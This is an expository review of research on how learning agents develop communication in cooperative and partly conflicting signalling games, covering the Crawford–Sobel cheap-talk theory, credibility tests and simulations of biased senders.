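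Lőrincz and colleagues started their simulated agents with all four probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6. The product of the two brackets is then at most 0.04, compared with 1 for a perfect code. The agents could also stop using the channel, and in some versions they lost some reward each time they spoke or listened. If this penalty is larger than the small early benefit, the agents can learn to stop communicating before a code forms. In the simulations, agents that did not model each other succeeded less often as the penalty rose. The rewards were not perfectly shared, because each agent had its own penalty, but both would have gained from a working code. The researchers note that the problem disappears if one agent keeps a fixed code, because the other can then learn it.

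Messages can go unused even when sending them carries no penalty. Eccles and colleagues explain that if one action is clearly best without communication, the receiver should ignore a message that is only slightly informative. If state A occurs 90% of the time in the two-state game, answering B after the symbol y raises the expected reward only if y is more than nine times as likely in state B as in state A. An untrained sender's messages fall far short of that ratio, so the receiver does best by always answering A, and the sender gets no feedback that would help it improve. Researchers often reward agents for choosing somewhat randomly to encourage exploration, which makes the problem worse by pushing the sender's messages back towards noise.

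The remedy that Eccles and colleagues proposed was to add two extra terms to the training. The first encourages positive signalling. It builds on the mutual information between the sender's message m and its experience x:

I(m; x) = H(m) − H(m | x)

H stands for entropy, a measure of unpredictability. H(m) is high if the sender uses many different symbols overall, and H(m | x) is low if its choice of symbol is predictable from what it has experienced. A sender therefore scores well by saying different things in different situations. Maximising this quantity directly led to poor results, so the researchers aimed for a moderate value of H(m | x), typically about half its maximum, rather than zero.

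The second term encourages positive listening. The training procedure runs the receiver's network once with the real messages and once with zeros in their place. It then rewards the receiver for any difference between the two sets of action probabilities.

Neither term specifies what a symbol should mean, and most ways of satisfying them are useless for the task. They are meant to get one agent to start using the channel, so that the other has something to learn from and the task reward can then shape what the symbols mean.

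Eccles and colleagues tried this in two games. In the first, the sender and receiver each saw a handwritten digit. The sender sent one of 20 possible symbols, and the receiver then had to give the sum of the two digits. Without communication, the receiver could be right only 10% of the time. In the second game, Treasure Hunt, one agent could easily find treasure at the bottom of one of four tunnels but could not reach it. The other agent could reach the treasure but had to search for it. The table shows results from 50 runs per condition. A run counts as successful if its reward was clearly higher than agents achieved without communication.

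| Extra training terms | Digits: successful runs (%) | Treasure Hunt: successful runs (%) | Treasure Hunt: average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 28 | 12.45 |
| Listening | 88 | 64 | 13.94 |
| Signalling | 98 | 84 | 14.22 |
| Both | 100 | 94 | 15.14 |

Rewarding the sender for influencing the receiver, an approach from other research, did not help in either game.

The order in which the agents learned supports the explanation. In the digits game, the researchers regularly calculated how much each agent could gain by making the best use of the channel. The sender's potential gain rose before the receiver's when the researchers encouraged listening, and after it when they encouraged signalling.

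No ordinary pair learned the digits game, although the photograph game was easy. One likely reason is that a blind guess between two photographs is right half the time, while lucky successes are much rarer in the digits game.

The extra terms made agents more likely to find a code, but not necessarily a good one. In a typical successful run of Treasure Hunt, the agent that could see the treasure watched only the rightmost tunnel and reported whether the treasure was there, leaving its partner to search the other three. The partner clearly acted on the messages, because when the researchers replaced them all with the symbol for that tunnel, it reached the tunnel in about 36 steps on average instead of 101.

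### Full reward without a common code

Two agents can earn the maximum reward and still use their symbols in opposite ways. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025), agents played both roles in a game with two states, red and green. The sender saw the state and sent a symbol, and the receiver opened or closed a switch. Each state had one correct switch position, but the agents did not know which it was. The sender also couldn't see what the receiver did, so the two shared only the symbol and the reward.

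After 10,000 rounds, pairs of agents earned the full reward. Yet if the sender had received its own symbol, it would have made the same choice as the receiver only 49% of the time, averaged over 1,000 repetitions. The two agents' choices almost always matched in about 40% of the repetitions and almost never matched in another 40%.

Suppose red calls for a closed switch. When agent 1 is the sender, it says x for red, and agent 2 closes the switch. When agent 2 is the sender, it says y for red, and agent 1 closes the switch. Communication succeeds in both directions, but the agents use different codes. The reward doesn't depend on whether the codes match, so they match only by chance.

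The mismatch lowered the reward when a third agent joined, with the group averaging only 80% of the maximum. Groups in which three agents all interacted from the start reached 99%, and their agents used symbols in the same way. With three agents, each receiver has to understand two senders using a single set of rules, and each sender has to be understood by two receivers, so they all need the same code. When two of the three agents did not interact during the first phase, the mismatches returned.

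Lazaridou and Baroni had already described neural agents that used different codes in different roles, and pairs of agents that developed a common code only when the community included a third agent. Kondylidis and colleagues show that the reward may not reflect this mismatch. A high score is good evidence that the agents conveyed information, but it doesn't show that they have a language they could use with other agents.

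### What cooperative training leaves untested

In all these experiments, the sender had no reason to mislead the receiver. A receiver trained with such a sender learns to act on messages without learning when to doubt them.

For many uses this may not matter. If one company operates every robot in a warehouse, a shared reward describes the job accurately, and faulty equipment is a more likely problem than deceit. Even there, researchers have often made communication too easy. *Robust and Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that most methods assume messages arrive instantly and reliably over a channel with unlimited capacity.

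The gap matters more if agents trained by different organisations have to deal with each other. Peters and colleagues suggest that partly competitive settings might be vital for developing resilient communication, because agents could learn to detect lies. That is plausible, but cooperative experiments can't test it. Some researchers have added opponents. *Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Communication Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), for example, studies what happens when a team's messages also reach the opposing team. But dealing with an opponent that overhears messages is a different problem from detecting false messages sent by a partner.

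Eccles and colleagues helped agents learn to cooperate by adding terms to the training objective that encourage senders to reveal what they know and receivers to act on what they hear. They tested these terms only in fully cooperative games, and warned that in other settings both habits could make an agent easier to exploit.

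## Why conflicting interests leave little to say

In a constant-sum game, anything the receiver gains from a message is the sender's loss, and a short proof shows that cheap talk cannot make either side better off than silence. The proof does not cover partly cooperative settings, where the amount a sender can communicate depends on how far its interests differ from the receiver's.

### The constant-sum argument

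Take the two-state game with the sender opposed to the receiver, where a correct answer earns the receiver 2 and costs the sender 2, and a wrong answer earns both of them 0. Without a channel, the receiver is right half the time, so it averages 1 and the sender averages −1. A cheap-talk channel cannot change these averages in equilibrium, for four reasons:

1. Messages do not enter the rewards. Only the state and the answer count.
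2. The receiver can ignore the messages. If it always answers A, it averages 1, so no equilibrium gives it less.
3. The sender can send noise. If it picks symbols without regard to the state, the receiver averages 1 whatever it does with them.
4. Gains and losses cancel. When noise holds the receiver to 1, the sender gets −1, so no equilibrium gives the sender less than that.

The receiver therefore averages at least 1 and the sender at least −1. Their rewards always add up to 0, so neither can average more. By the same reasoning, the receiver in any constant-sum game with cheap talk averages the most it could earn without messages.

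A truthful code would not last in this game, because the sender would average −2 with it and could do better by swapping its two symbols.

The proof is about rewards, however, and information can pass without affecting them. Suppose each state also has a colour that affects neither agent's reward, and the receiver can write its answer in red or green ink. The sender could name the colour and the receiver could match it, and neither would have a reason to stop. This is information transfer, because the receiver's action depends on something only the sender knows. It is not communication in the strict sense, which requires both sides to do better than they would with silence.

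### How a biased sender can still be believed

Most conflicts of interest are partial. Farrell and Rabin describe a version of the Sally example in which her ability can take any value, and Rayco sets both her pay and the demands of her job according to how able it believes she is. Sally would like Rayco to overrate her a little, so that it pays her more, but not so much that it gives her a job she can't handle.

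If Rayco took her claims at face value, she would exaggerate. If it discounted them, she could exaggerate more to compensate. This gives Rayco reason to ignore precise claims about her ability, but Farrell and Rabin point out that vaguer claims may still be informative. If Rayco distinguishes only a few levels of ability, the smallest exaggeration she could make may be too large to benefit her.

The idea comes from Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In the simplest version of their model, the state θ is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The sender sees θ and sends a message, and the receiver then chooses a number y. Each side wants to keep its own loss small:

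receiver's loss = (y − θ)²

sender's loss = (y − θ − b)²

The receiver wants y to equal θ, and the sender wants it to equal θ + b, where b is the bias.

Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium the sender effectively divides the range of states into intervals and reports only which interval contains θ. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist and confirms the theorem.

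The receiver's best reply to a message is the midpoint of the interval it names. Call the boundaries between intervals a₁, a₂ and so on, with a₀ = 0 and a_N = 1. In a state exactly on a boundary, the sender must be indifferent between the message for the interval below and the message for the interval above. Otherwise, senders in states just to one side of the boundary would switch messages. The sender's ideal action at the boundary, a_i + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

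a_i + b = ½ × [(a_{i−1} + a_i)/2 + (a_i + a_{i+1})/2]

Rearranging gives

a_{i+1} − a_i = (a_i − a_{i−1}) + 4b

Each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it, because the sender is always tempted to claim a higher state. A longer interval puts the next action further away, which makes that claim less attractive.

If the lowest interval has length L, then N intervals have a total length of NL + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Since L has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if

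2bN(N − 1) < 1

When b = 0.1, the left side is 0.4 for two intervals and 1.2 for three, so two is the maximum. The upper interval must be 0.4 longer than the lower one, which puts the boundary at 0.3. The receiver chooses 0.15 after the low message and 0.65 after the high one.

In state 0.25, for example, the sender's ideal action is 0.35. The low message leads to an action 0.20 below that, and the high message to one 0.30 above it. The sender would like to exaggerate slightly, but the high message exaggerates too much, so it sends the low one.

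The receiver's average loss within an interval is the square of the interval's length divided by 12. Weighting the two intervals by how often they occur gives

0.3 × 0.3²/12 + 0.7 × 0.7²/12 ≈ 0.031

Under babbling, the receiver always chooses 0.5 and has an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. The sender's average loss is always b² higher than the receiver's, so it falls from 0.093 under babbling to 0.041 with communication. Both sides gain from communicating, although their interests differ in every state.

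The table shows the most informative equilibrium for several values of b.

| Bias b | Intervals | Boundaries | Receiver's average loss | Sender's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.061 | 0.101 |
| 0.25 | 1 | none | 0.083 | 0.146 |

When b is 0.25 or more, babbling is the only equilibrium, so cheap talk can fail long before a game becomes constant-sum. Both sides would still gain if the sender always reported the exact state and the receiver believed it. At b = 0.25, the receiver's loss would be zero and the sender's would fall from 0.146 to 0.063. But a receiver that believed every report would give the sender a reason to exaggerate, so honest reporting is not an equilibrium.

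The number of intervals is a maximum, and equilibria with fewer also exist. At b = 0.05, the agents could settle on three intervals, two, or just one, in which case the message conveys nothing. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under some further assumptions, both sides would choose the equilibrium with the most intervals if they could choose before the sender saw the state. Untrained agents cannot make this choice, so the theory limits how much they can communicate in equilibrium but does not predict that they will reach that limit.

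### Why a larger vocabulary does not help

Suppose the sender and receiver have three symbols at b = 0.1 and start by dividing the states into equal thirds. The receiver's three actions are then 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. A sender in state 0.3 wants an action of 0.4, so it does better with the middle symbol than with the low one. Every sender between 0.233 and 1/3 has the same reason to switch, so the low symbol comes to mean "below 0.233". The receiver lowers its actions to match, which gives more senders a reason to switch to a higher symbol.

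If the two sides keep taking turns to make their best reply, the boundary between the low and middle symbols falls to 0.158, 0.102, 0.060, 0.028 and then 0.005. On the next turn, nobody uses the low symbol. The remaining boundary then approaches 0.3, its value in the two-interval equilibrium. More symbols would not change which equilibria are possible, because the extra ones would either go unused or become synonyms.

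Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Cheap Talk*, proved that a sender never needs more symbols than there are states to get its best equilibrium outcome, and it may need fewer. In an example from *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, the sender and receiver agree on the best act in one of three states but not in the other two. If the sender identified either of those two states exactly, the receiver would choose an act worth 10 to itself and 2 to the sender. If the sender says only that the state is one of those two, the receiver chooses a compromise worth 8 to itself and 10 to the sender.

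Garrido-Merchán concludes that misaligned rewards impose "a hard limit that no architecture can exceed", which is correct for agents in equilibrium. A wider channel lets a network send more symbols, but the rewards still determine how many of them a receiver has reason to tell apart.

Researchers have also read the theory as stricter than it is. Any bias above zero rules out perfectly precise communication, but in the example with squared losses, some communication remains possible until b reaches 0.25. Cao and colleagues trained self-interested agents that failed to use a cheap-talk channel in a negotiation game. They called this consistent with Sobel and Crawford's analysis, which they summarised as predicting no communication once interests diverge "by a finite amount".

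Lazaridou and Baroni later repeated that the negotiation result corroborated the theory. The result is compatible with the theory, but a working code would also have been compatible if the agents' interests were close enough. To tell whether the theory predicts silence in the negotiation game, researchers would need to work out whether the game has an informative equilibrium. If it does, the agents' silence may be a failure of learning.

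### Which messages are credible

Farrell and Rabin offer a test that does not require a measure of bias. They call a message self-signalling if the sender wants the receiver to believe it if and only if it is true. When Sally prefers the job that suits her ability, "my ability is high" is self-signalling. If she earns 2 in the demanding job and 0 in the other whatever her ability, the message is not self-signalling, because she would want the receiver to believe it even if it were false.

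Agents may also talk about their plans. Farrell and Rabin add a second test for such messages, which is whether they are self-committing, meaning that the speaker has a reason to carry out the plan if the listener believes it. Two people who want to eat together can rely on "I'm going to Eatery 2" because it passes both tests.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate is not credible. Farrell and Rabin use a version in which two workers, Susan and Roberto, earn 7 each if both work hard and 6 each if neither does. If only one works hard, that one earns 5 and the other earns 8. Susan wants Roberto to believe she will work hard whatever she plans to do, and she earns more by slacking whether or not he believes her. Both would earn more if they both worked hard than if they both slacked, but talking gives neither of them a reason to work hard.

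The Stag Hunt is harder to judge. In Farrell and Rabin's version, two hunters earn 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, the stag hunter earns 0 and the rabbit hunter earns 8. The message "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, because if the partner believes it, the speaker does best to hunt stag. But it isn't self-signalling, because a speaker who plans to hunt rabbits also wants the partner to hunt stag, which leaves more rabbits. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that the message is therefore worthless. Farrell and Rabin suspect that talking would still help a good deal.

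Two versions of Stag Hunt with the same two equilibria can give agents different reasons to believe each other if their rewards differ slightly. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's version, foraging earned 1 whatever the other player did, so a forager had nothing to gain from luring a partner into hunting alone.

Communicating in equilibrium can even leave the sender worse off than silence. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. If she tells Rayco, it hires her for that task, and she earns 2 while Rayco earns 5. If Rayco learns nothing, it hires her as a manager who chooses the task herself, and both earn 3. Sally would rather keep quiet, but if Rayco interprets every possible message as naming one of the tasks, a random message would get her the wrong job half the time and earn her 1.5 on average, so she does better to tell the truth.

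The constant-sum argument fails in other games because noise protects a sender only if the receiver's failure to learn anything is automatically the sender's gain. Here, noise would hurt both Sally and Rayco. Farrell and Rabin consider the truthful equilibrium implausible for people, who can say "I won't tell you" and expect the other person to understand. Agents that start without a language have no such phrase, so a receiver might learn to treat every symbol, including a blank one, as referring to one of the two tasks.

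### How often informative equilibria exist

The bias b can be used only when states and actions lie along a line. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013), in *Communication and Common Interest*, used a cruder measure that applies to a much wider range of games. They generated cheap-talk games with three equally likely states, three symbols and three acts, drawing each reward at random from the whole numbers 0 to 99. For each state, they counted the pairs of acts that the sender and receiver ranked in opposite orders. They averaged these counts over the states and rescaled the result to give a score, C, which is 1 if the two rankings always agree and 0 if they are reversed in every state.

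The researchers examined 1,500 games at each level of C, looking for Nash equilibria in which the receiver's act depended on the state. At low levels of C, a small minority of games had one. The share rose steadily with common interest but did not reach 100% even at C = 1. In about one in nine of those games the same act was best in every state, so the receiver had nothing to learn. The search method can miss equilibria, so the true shares may be higher.

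A few games had informative equilibria even at C = 0. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez constructed a simple example, shown here with the sender's reward first.

| State | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 5 | 6, 0 | 0, 6 |
| 2 | 2, 4 | 0, 6 | 6, 0 |
| 3 | 2, 1 | 3, 0 | 0, 3 |

In equilibrium, the sender sends x in state 1 and y in state 3, and chooses between them at random in state 2. The receiver responds to x with act 1. It responds to y with act 2 with probability 2/3 and act 3 with probability 1/3. The receiver's acts carry 0.67 bits of information about the state, out of a possible 1.58.

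This arrangement is stable because x is ambiguous. In state 1 the receiver would prefer act 3, but x might also mean state 2, where act 3 would earn it nothing. After x, the receiver earns 4.67 on average from act 1 and only 4 from act 3. The sender can't earn more by choosing symbols differently either.

As with the coloured ink, information passes but neither side benefits. The receiver averages 3.33 and the sender 3, exactly what they would get if the receiver ignored the messages and always chose act 1.

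In a second game that Godfrey-Smith and Martínez constructed, the rankings are again reversed in every state, but the informative equilibrium raises both players' average rewards, the receiver's from 5 to 5.05 and the sender's from at most 3.33 to 3.48. These gains are tiny, but they show that opposite preferences in every state do not make a game constant-sum. The total reward still varies, and an ambiguous code can lead to outcomes where it is higher. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez did not claim to have found informative equilibria in constant-sum games.

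An equilibrium might exist without any learning process finding it. *Common Interest and Signaling Games* (Martínez and Godfrey-Smith, 2015) simulated populations of senders and receivers evolving from random starting points. Across ten levels of common interest (C), the share of simulations that ended with informative signalling correlated at 0.999 with the share of games that had informative equilibria in the earlier study. This is good evidence that common interest matters for signalling in random games of this size, though it comes from evolving populations rather than neural networks.

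For any particular game, C is only a rough guide, and a general rule as simple as 2bN(N − 1) < 1 is unlikely to exist. Babichenko and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has an equilibrium that gives the receiver more than babbling does, so no known method is fast for all large games. The small games in many experiments are easier. When the receiver has only two actions, or the number of states is small and fixed, a computer can efficiently find the sender's best equilibrium.

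### Assumptions an objector can reject

Crawford and Sobel's result depends on the sender being unable to commit in advance to how it will report. At b = 0.1, a sender that could commit to reporting the exact state would cut its average loss from 0.041 to 0.01. The result also assumes that the receiver cannot check messages and that sending them does not lower the sender's payoff. A message can be credible even when interests conflict if it is impossible to send falsely, or if sending it lowers a liar's payoff more than an honest sender's.

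Another assumption is that the sender and receiver meet only once. Cao and colleagues suspected this was partly why their self-interested agents failed to communicate, since agents that meet repeatedly can punish each other for lying.

Finally, the theory describes agents that have reached an equilibrium, and learning agents may never reach one. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) reports simulations in which a biased sender learned from its rewards. The sender kept changing its code, and both it and the receiver did better than in the best equilibrium that Sobel and Crawford's theory allows.

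## What learning agents do under partial conflict

Like the biased sender studied by Calvano and colleagues, some other learners never settle on a code. In *Some dynamics of signaling games*, Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues observe that theorists long analysed signalling mostly through equilibria and only more recently began to study how it changes over time.

### A game on a circle

In the circular game of Noukhovitch and colleagues, the sender sees its own target, which is a random angle. The receiver's target is b degrees further around the circle, but the receiver never sees it. The sender sends one symbol, and the receiver responds with an angle. Each agent's loss is the distance from that angle to its own target, measured the shorter way around the circle. If b is 60° and the sender's target is 100°, the receiver's target is 160°, and a response of 150° gives the receiver a loss of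 10° and the sender a loss of 50°.

If the symbols carry no information, each side loses 90° on average, whatever the receiver answers. The symbols are the receiver's only source of information, so an average loss below 90° for either side shows that they carry some information.

Each agent had a small network with two hidden layers, and the receiver learned from exact gradients of its own loss. The researchers tested biases from 0° to 180° in steps of 30°. For each bias, they tried 100 random combinations of the two learning rates, the network sizes, the vocabulary size (64, 128 or 256 symbols) and the strength of the incentive to explore. They averaged results over five random starts and reported the combination with the lowest joint loss (the sum of the two agents' losses).

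The lowest joint loss rose with the bias. At small and moderate biases, it was clearly below the 180° loss without communication, but at a bias of 120°, information transfer became "chaotic and negligible". At a bias of 180°, the messages were uninformative after some early instability. Noukhovitch and colleagues concluded that communication is proportional to cooperation.

### How much of the trend is arithmetic

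Part of this trend would appear even if the agents communicated equally well at every bias. The distances from any answer to the two targets add up to at least the bias, b, so the joint loss cannot fall below b.

Suppose the sender always uses four symbols, one for each quarter of the circle, and the receiver always gives the answer that is best for itself. The symbols carry two bits of information whatever the bias, but the joint loss rises as the bias grows.

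| Bias | Receiver's average loss | Sender's average loss | Joint loss | Lowest possible joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 22.5° | 22.5° | 45° | 0° |
| 30° | 22.5° | 32.5° | 55° | 30° |
| 60° | 22.5° | 60° | 82.5° | 60° |
| 90° | 22.5° | 90° | 112.5° | 90° |
| 120° | 22.5° | 120° | 142.5° | 120° |
| 150° | 22.5° | 147.5° | 170° | 150° |
| 180° | 22.5° | 157.5° | 180° | 180° |

A rising joint loss is therefore weak evidence that less information is passing. At 180° the joint loss is always 180°, so only the separate losses can show whether the receiver has learned anything.

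The result at 120° is more informative because the agents could have cut their joint loss by up to 60° there and achieved almost none of that. Communication therefore faded as the conflict grew, but seven joint losses are not enough to establish that it faded in proportion.

Choosing the best of 100 combinations is a fair way to show that agents can learn to communicate at a given bias, but it doesn't show that they usually will. Noukhovitch and colleagues also plotted all 100 combinations and found that the two agents usually did about equally well, with the receiver slightly ahead, but they did not count how many combinations did better than no communication. The search strengthens the evidence of failure at 120°, where even the best of the 100 achieved little. That limit may still be specific to this set-up, because a version with continuous messages passed much more information at 120°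 and 150°, often to the sender's disadvantage.

### A code that goes round in circles

Noukhovitch and colleagues say that their results match the theory of Crawford and Sobel, but they did not work out the equilibria of their own game, which is played on a circle rather than a line. On a line, each interval must be 4b longer than its neighbour on one side, where b is the bias, and the shortest interval sits at the end. The same rule applies to arcs of a circle, but a circle has no end, so the arcs would have to keep growing all the way round until the first arc was longer than itself. If the receiver gives one definite answer to each symbol, as this network does, no informative code can therefore be an equilibrium at any bias above zero.

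The agents communicated anyway at small and moderate biases, and the four-symbol code suggests how. Suppose the two sides take turns to make their best reply:

1. The sender switches to whichever symbol brings the answer closest to its own target.
2. The receiver notices that its answers now suit the sender, and moves all four of them b degrees round.
3. The sender switches again, and the code keeps rotating.

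The symbols still divide the circle into quarters at every step, so the code stays just as informative, but the agents' shares of the benefit change. At a bias of 60°, the receiver loses 22.5° and the sender 60° just after the receiver adjusts, and these losses swap just after the sender adjusts. In both cases, each agent loses less than the 90° it would lose without communication.

Above 90°, the agent that adjusted less recently does worse than it would without communication. A sender can avoid this by sending noise, and a receiver can avoid it by ignoring the symbols. This may be why communication had collapsed by 120°.

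Networks that change gradually may not rotate their codes so neatly. But Noukhovitch and colleagues mention in a footnote that their agents generally never converged to one policy, even though their losses levelled off. We would expect this if the agents' codes kept changing. Their positive result is therefore better evidence about learning out of equilibrium than about the equilibria that Crawford and Sobel described.

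### A learning sender and a receiver that keeps up

Calvano and colleagues directly studied a changing code in a version of Crawford and Sobel's game with a finite number of states. Their motivating example is a rental platform such as Airbnb, which suggests prices to hosts but may prefer prices other than those best for the hosts.

The sender is a Q-learner. It keeps a table with an estimate Q(x, m) of the reward it will get from sending message m in state x. After each round, it updates the estimate for the pair it has just used:

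Q(x, m) ← (1 − α)Q(x, m) + αu

Here u is the reward and α is the learning rate. The sender usually chooses a message with a high estimate, but a setting called the temperature, which falls over time, makes its choices more random early in training. The sender also always keeps a small probability of sending a completely random message.

In every round, the receiver is given the sender's current rule, but not the state or whether the message was random. It answers with the average state in which the sender would send that message. Because it has the rule, it doesn't have to learn.

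When interests align, this sender cannot keep babbling. Suppose there are 21 states, evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and the sender uses 21 messages equally often in all of them, so the receiver always answers 0.5. If the sender by chance becomes twice as likely to use one message in state 0.2, the receiver's answer to that message falls to 0.486. In state 0.2, the message now brings a slightly smaller loss than the others, 0.082 instead of about 0.090, so the sender uses it more. In state 0.9 it brings a larger loss, so the sender uses it less. Both changes lower the receiver's answer further, and the message gradually comes to mean a low state.

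In this game the receiver can answer with any number, so it responds at once to even the smallest difference in how the sender uses its messages. Eccles and colleagues' agents could not start communicating as easily, because a receiver with only a few possible actions often does best to ignore a slightly informative message.

Calvano and colleagues proved that, when interests are aligned, any code the sender settles on yields a large share of the possible gain over babbling. With 21 states the share is at least 98%, and it approaches 100% as the number of states grows. In 1,000 simulations that began with babbling, the share ranged from 98.0% to 99.5%.

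This doesn't mean that the sender reveals 98% of what it knows. Under squared losses, reporting only whether the state is in the upper or lower half achieves about three-quarters of the gain. The least useful code that can survive with 21 states divides them into only nine groups, with single states in the middle and a group of four at each end.

Random exploration explains why the sender does not fully reveal the state. A message meaning 0.1 may have been chosen at random in some other state, so the receiver answers slightly above 0.1. The sender can offset this by using the message for a lower state, which also blurs the message's meaning. Near the ends of the scale, several states end up sharing a message. In the main simulations, the sender never kept a fully revealing code, even when it started with one. Lowering the temperature very slowly almost always solved the problem.

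### Why a biased sender never settles

Calvano and colleagues then gave the sender a bias and proved that when this bias exceeds 1/(2(K − 1)), where K is the number of states, none of the game's equilibria, including babbling, is a stable outcome of the learning process. With 21 states, the threshold is 0.025.

The argument starts from the fact that every equilibrium under such a bias groups states together, so the sender has more messages than it needs. It can treat the surplus messages in two ways, and both are unstable:

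- The sender may use several messages as synonyms for the same group. Any small difference between them then grows, just as it does under babbling, and the group splits.
- The sender may leave some messages unused. Random exploration still produces them occasionally, equally often in every state, so the receiver answers them with 0.5. That answer is attractive to a sender whose state is about 0.5 − b.

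In the two-interval equilibrium at b = 0.1, the receiver answers 0.15 or 0.65. A sender in state 0.4 wants an answer of 0.5 but gets 0.65. In ordinary equilibrium analysis, the receiver can interpret an unused message in whatever way discourages the sender from trying it. With exploration, however, every unused message carries no information about the state, so the receiver answers it with 0.5. The sender in state 0.4 therefore starts to use such a message, and the equilibrium breaks down.

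If no equilibrium is stable, the code must keep changing. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the highest states formed one or more stable groups, each with its own message. Below a cutoff, the code came close to revealing each state exactly but never stopped moving, in a pattern that Calvano and colleagues compare to an escalator:

1. In each state below the cutoff, the sender learns to use the message for a higher state, because it wants a higher answer.
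2. The receiver lowers its answer to that message, since it now covers lower states as well.
3. In the higher states, the sender moves on to messages that still bring higher answers.
4. The message for the lowest state falls out of use, except for random exploration, and the receiver's answer to it drifts towards 0.5.
5. In states near the middle, the sender discovers that this message has become useful and takes it up, leaving behind the lower states that had begun to share its old message.

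The sender kept exaggerating, but the receiver corrected for each exaggeration as soon as it appeared. Both agents did better on average than in the best equilibrium of the static game.

The sender benefits even though its exaggerations always fail, because its average loss is the receiver's plus b². Since b² is fixed, both gain from precise messages. In equilibrium, messages must be vague to keep the sender from exaggerating. But when the sender keeps exaggerating and the receiver quickly corrects for it, the messages stay precise.

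When interests were aligned, lowering the temperature very slowly helped the sender reach a fully revealing code, but with a bias, slower cooling eventually made the final cycle worse for the sender. Calvano and colleagues conclude that a designer who is unsure whether a bias exists may prefer to reduce exploration faster, even when training time is not a constraint.

### When both sides have to learn

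Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, simulated a similar game in which the receiver was also a Q-learner. The game had six states from 0 to 1, six messages and eleven possible answers. They ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 biases between 0 and 0.5.

All these simulations settled down, most of them in an equilibrium. The exceptions occurred mainly near the biases where the set of possible equilibria changes, and even there the agents would have gained very little by switching to their best reply.

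The agents communicated less information as the bias rose. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, they reached either the most informative equilibrium or the next most informative one, tending toward the latter when the sender was nearly indifferent between the two. Above 0.3, babbling was the only equilibrium.

When the bias was below 0.1, the agents did less well than they could have. The six states are 0.2 apart, so a sender with a bias this small has no reason to claim the next state up, and full honesty is an equilibrium. The agents played this equilibrium only when the bias was close to zero. At a bias of about 0.05, they had already fallen back to the equilibrium that is the best available when the bias is just above 0.1.

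These results support Sobel and Crawford's theory more directly than the circular game does, because Condorelli and Furlan could compare each outcome with the equilibria of the same game. They also conflict with the escalator.

| | Condorelli and Furlan | Calvano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| States in the main simulations | 6 | 21 |
| Receiver | Learns by trial and error | Knows the sender's current rule |
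| Exploration | Fades to nothing | Continues at a low level |
| Biases above zero | 100 values up to 0.5 | 0.1 and 0.2 |
| Outcome with a bias | Usually settles in an equilibrium | Keeps cycling |
| Information with a bias | At most about the best equilibrium | More than the best equilibrium |
| Effect of reducing exploration more slowly, with a bias | Closer to the best equilibrium | Eventually worse for the sender |

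The most likely explanation is what happens to unused messages. In Calvano and colleagues' model, continued exploration and a fully informed receiver guarantee that an unused message brings an answer close to 0.5, which gives the sender a reason to use it. When Condorelli and Furlan gave their sender nine messages for six states, it learned to avoid the surplus ones, and the receiver's learned answers to them gave it no reason to return to them. As exploration faded, those answers stopped changing. But the two studies differ in several ways, and neither varied these features one at a time, so this remains a conjecture.

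In one of Condorelli and Furlan's variations, lower states were more likely than higher ones. The sender did better than under babbling and the receiver did worse, although the receiver could have avoided the loss by ignoring the messages. Condorelli and Furlan could not explain this result, but they suspect that the small set of possible answers left the receiver with several equally good replies. Even simple learners, then, can settle on a code that harms one of them.

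Condorelli and Furlan note that people in laboratory versions of this game commonly reveal more than the most informative equilibrium predicts. Among the learning agents, only those of Calvano and colleagues exceeded this equilibrium limit, and they did so by cycling.

### Information between complete opponents

If a code that keeps changing can beat the equilibrium limit under partial conflict, it might also carry information in a constant-sum game. In *Deterministic Chaos and the Evolution of Meaning* (2012), Elliott Wagner proved that it can. Noukhovitch and colleagues summarise the result as showing that behaviour that never converges can sustain partial information transfer in a zero-sum signalling game.

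Wagner's senders and receivers change according to the replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in a large population. A strategy spreads if it earns more than the population average and declines if it earns less:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ[W(Sᵢ) − W(S)]

Here xᵢ is the share of the population using strategy Sᵢ, W(Sᵢ) is its average payoff, and W(S) is the average payoff for the whole population. Skyrms (2009), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, explains that these equations also describe a limiting case of reinforcement learning, which makes Wagner's result relevant to learning agents.

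The two-state game with opposed interests shows how information could persist. If senders happen to use x more often in state A, receivers that answer A to x earn more and become more common. Senders that use x in state B then earn more, and the association begins to reverse. While senders and receivers keep adapting to each other, x usually carries some information about the state, even though its meaning keeps changing.

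This is consistent with the proof that cheap talk cannot change either side's average reward in an equilibrium of a constant-sum game, because Wagner's populations are not in equilibrium. It is also not communication in the strict sense, because the two sides cannot both gain.

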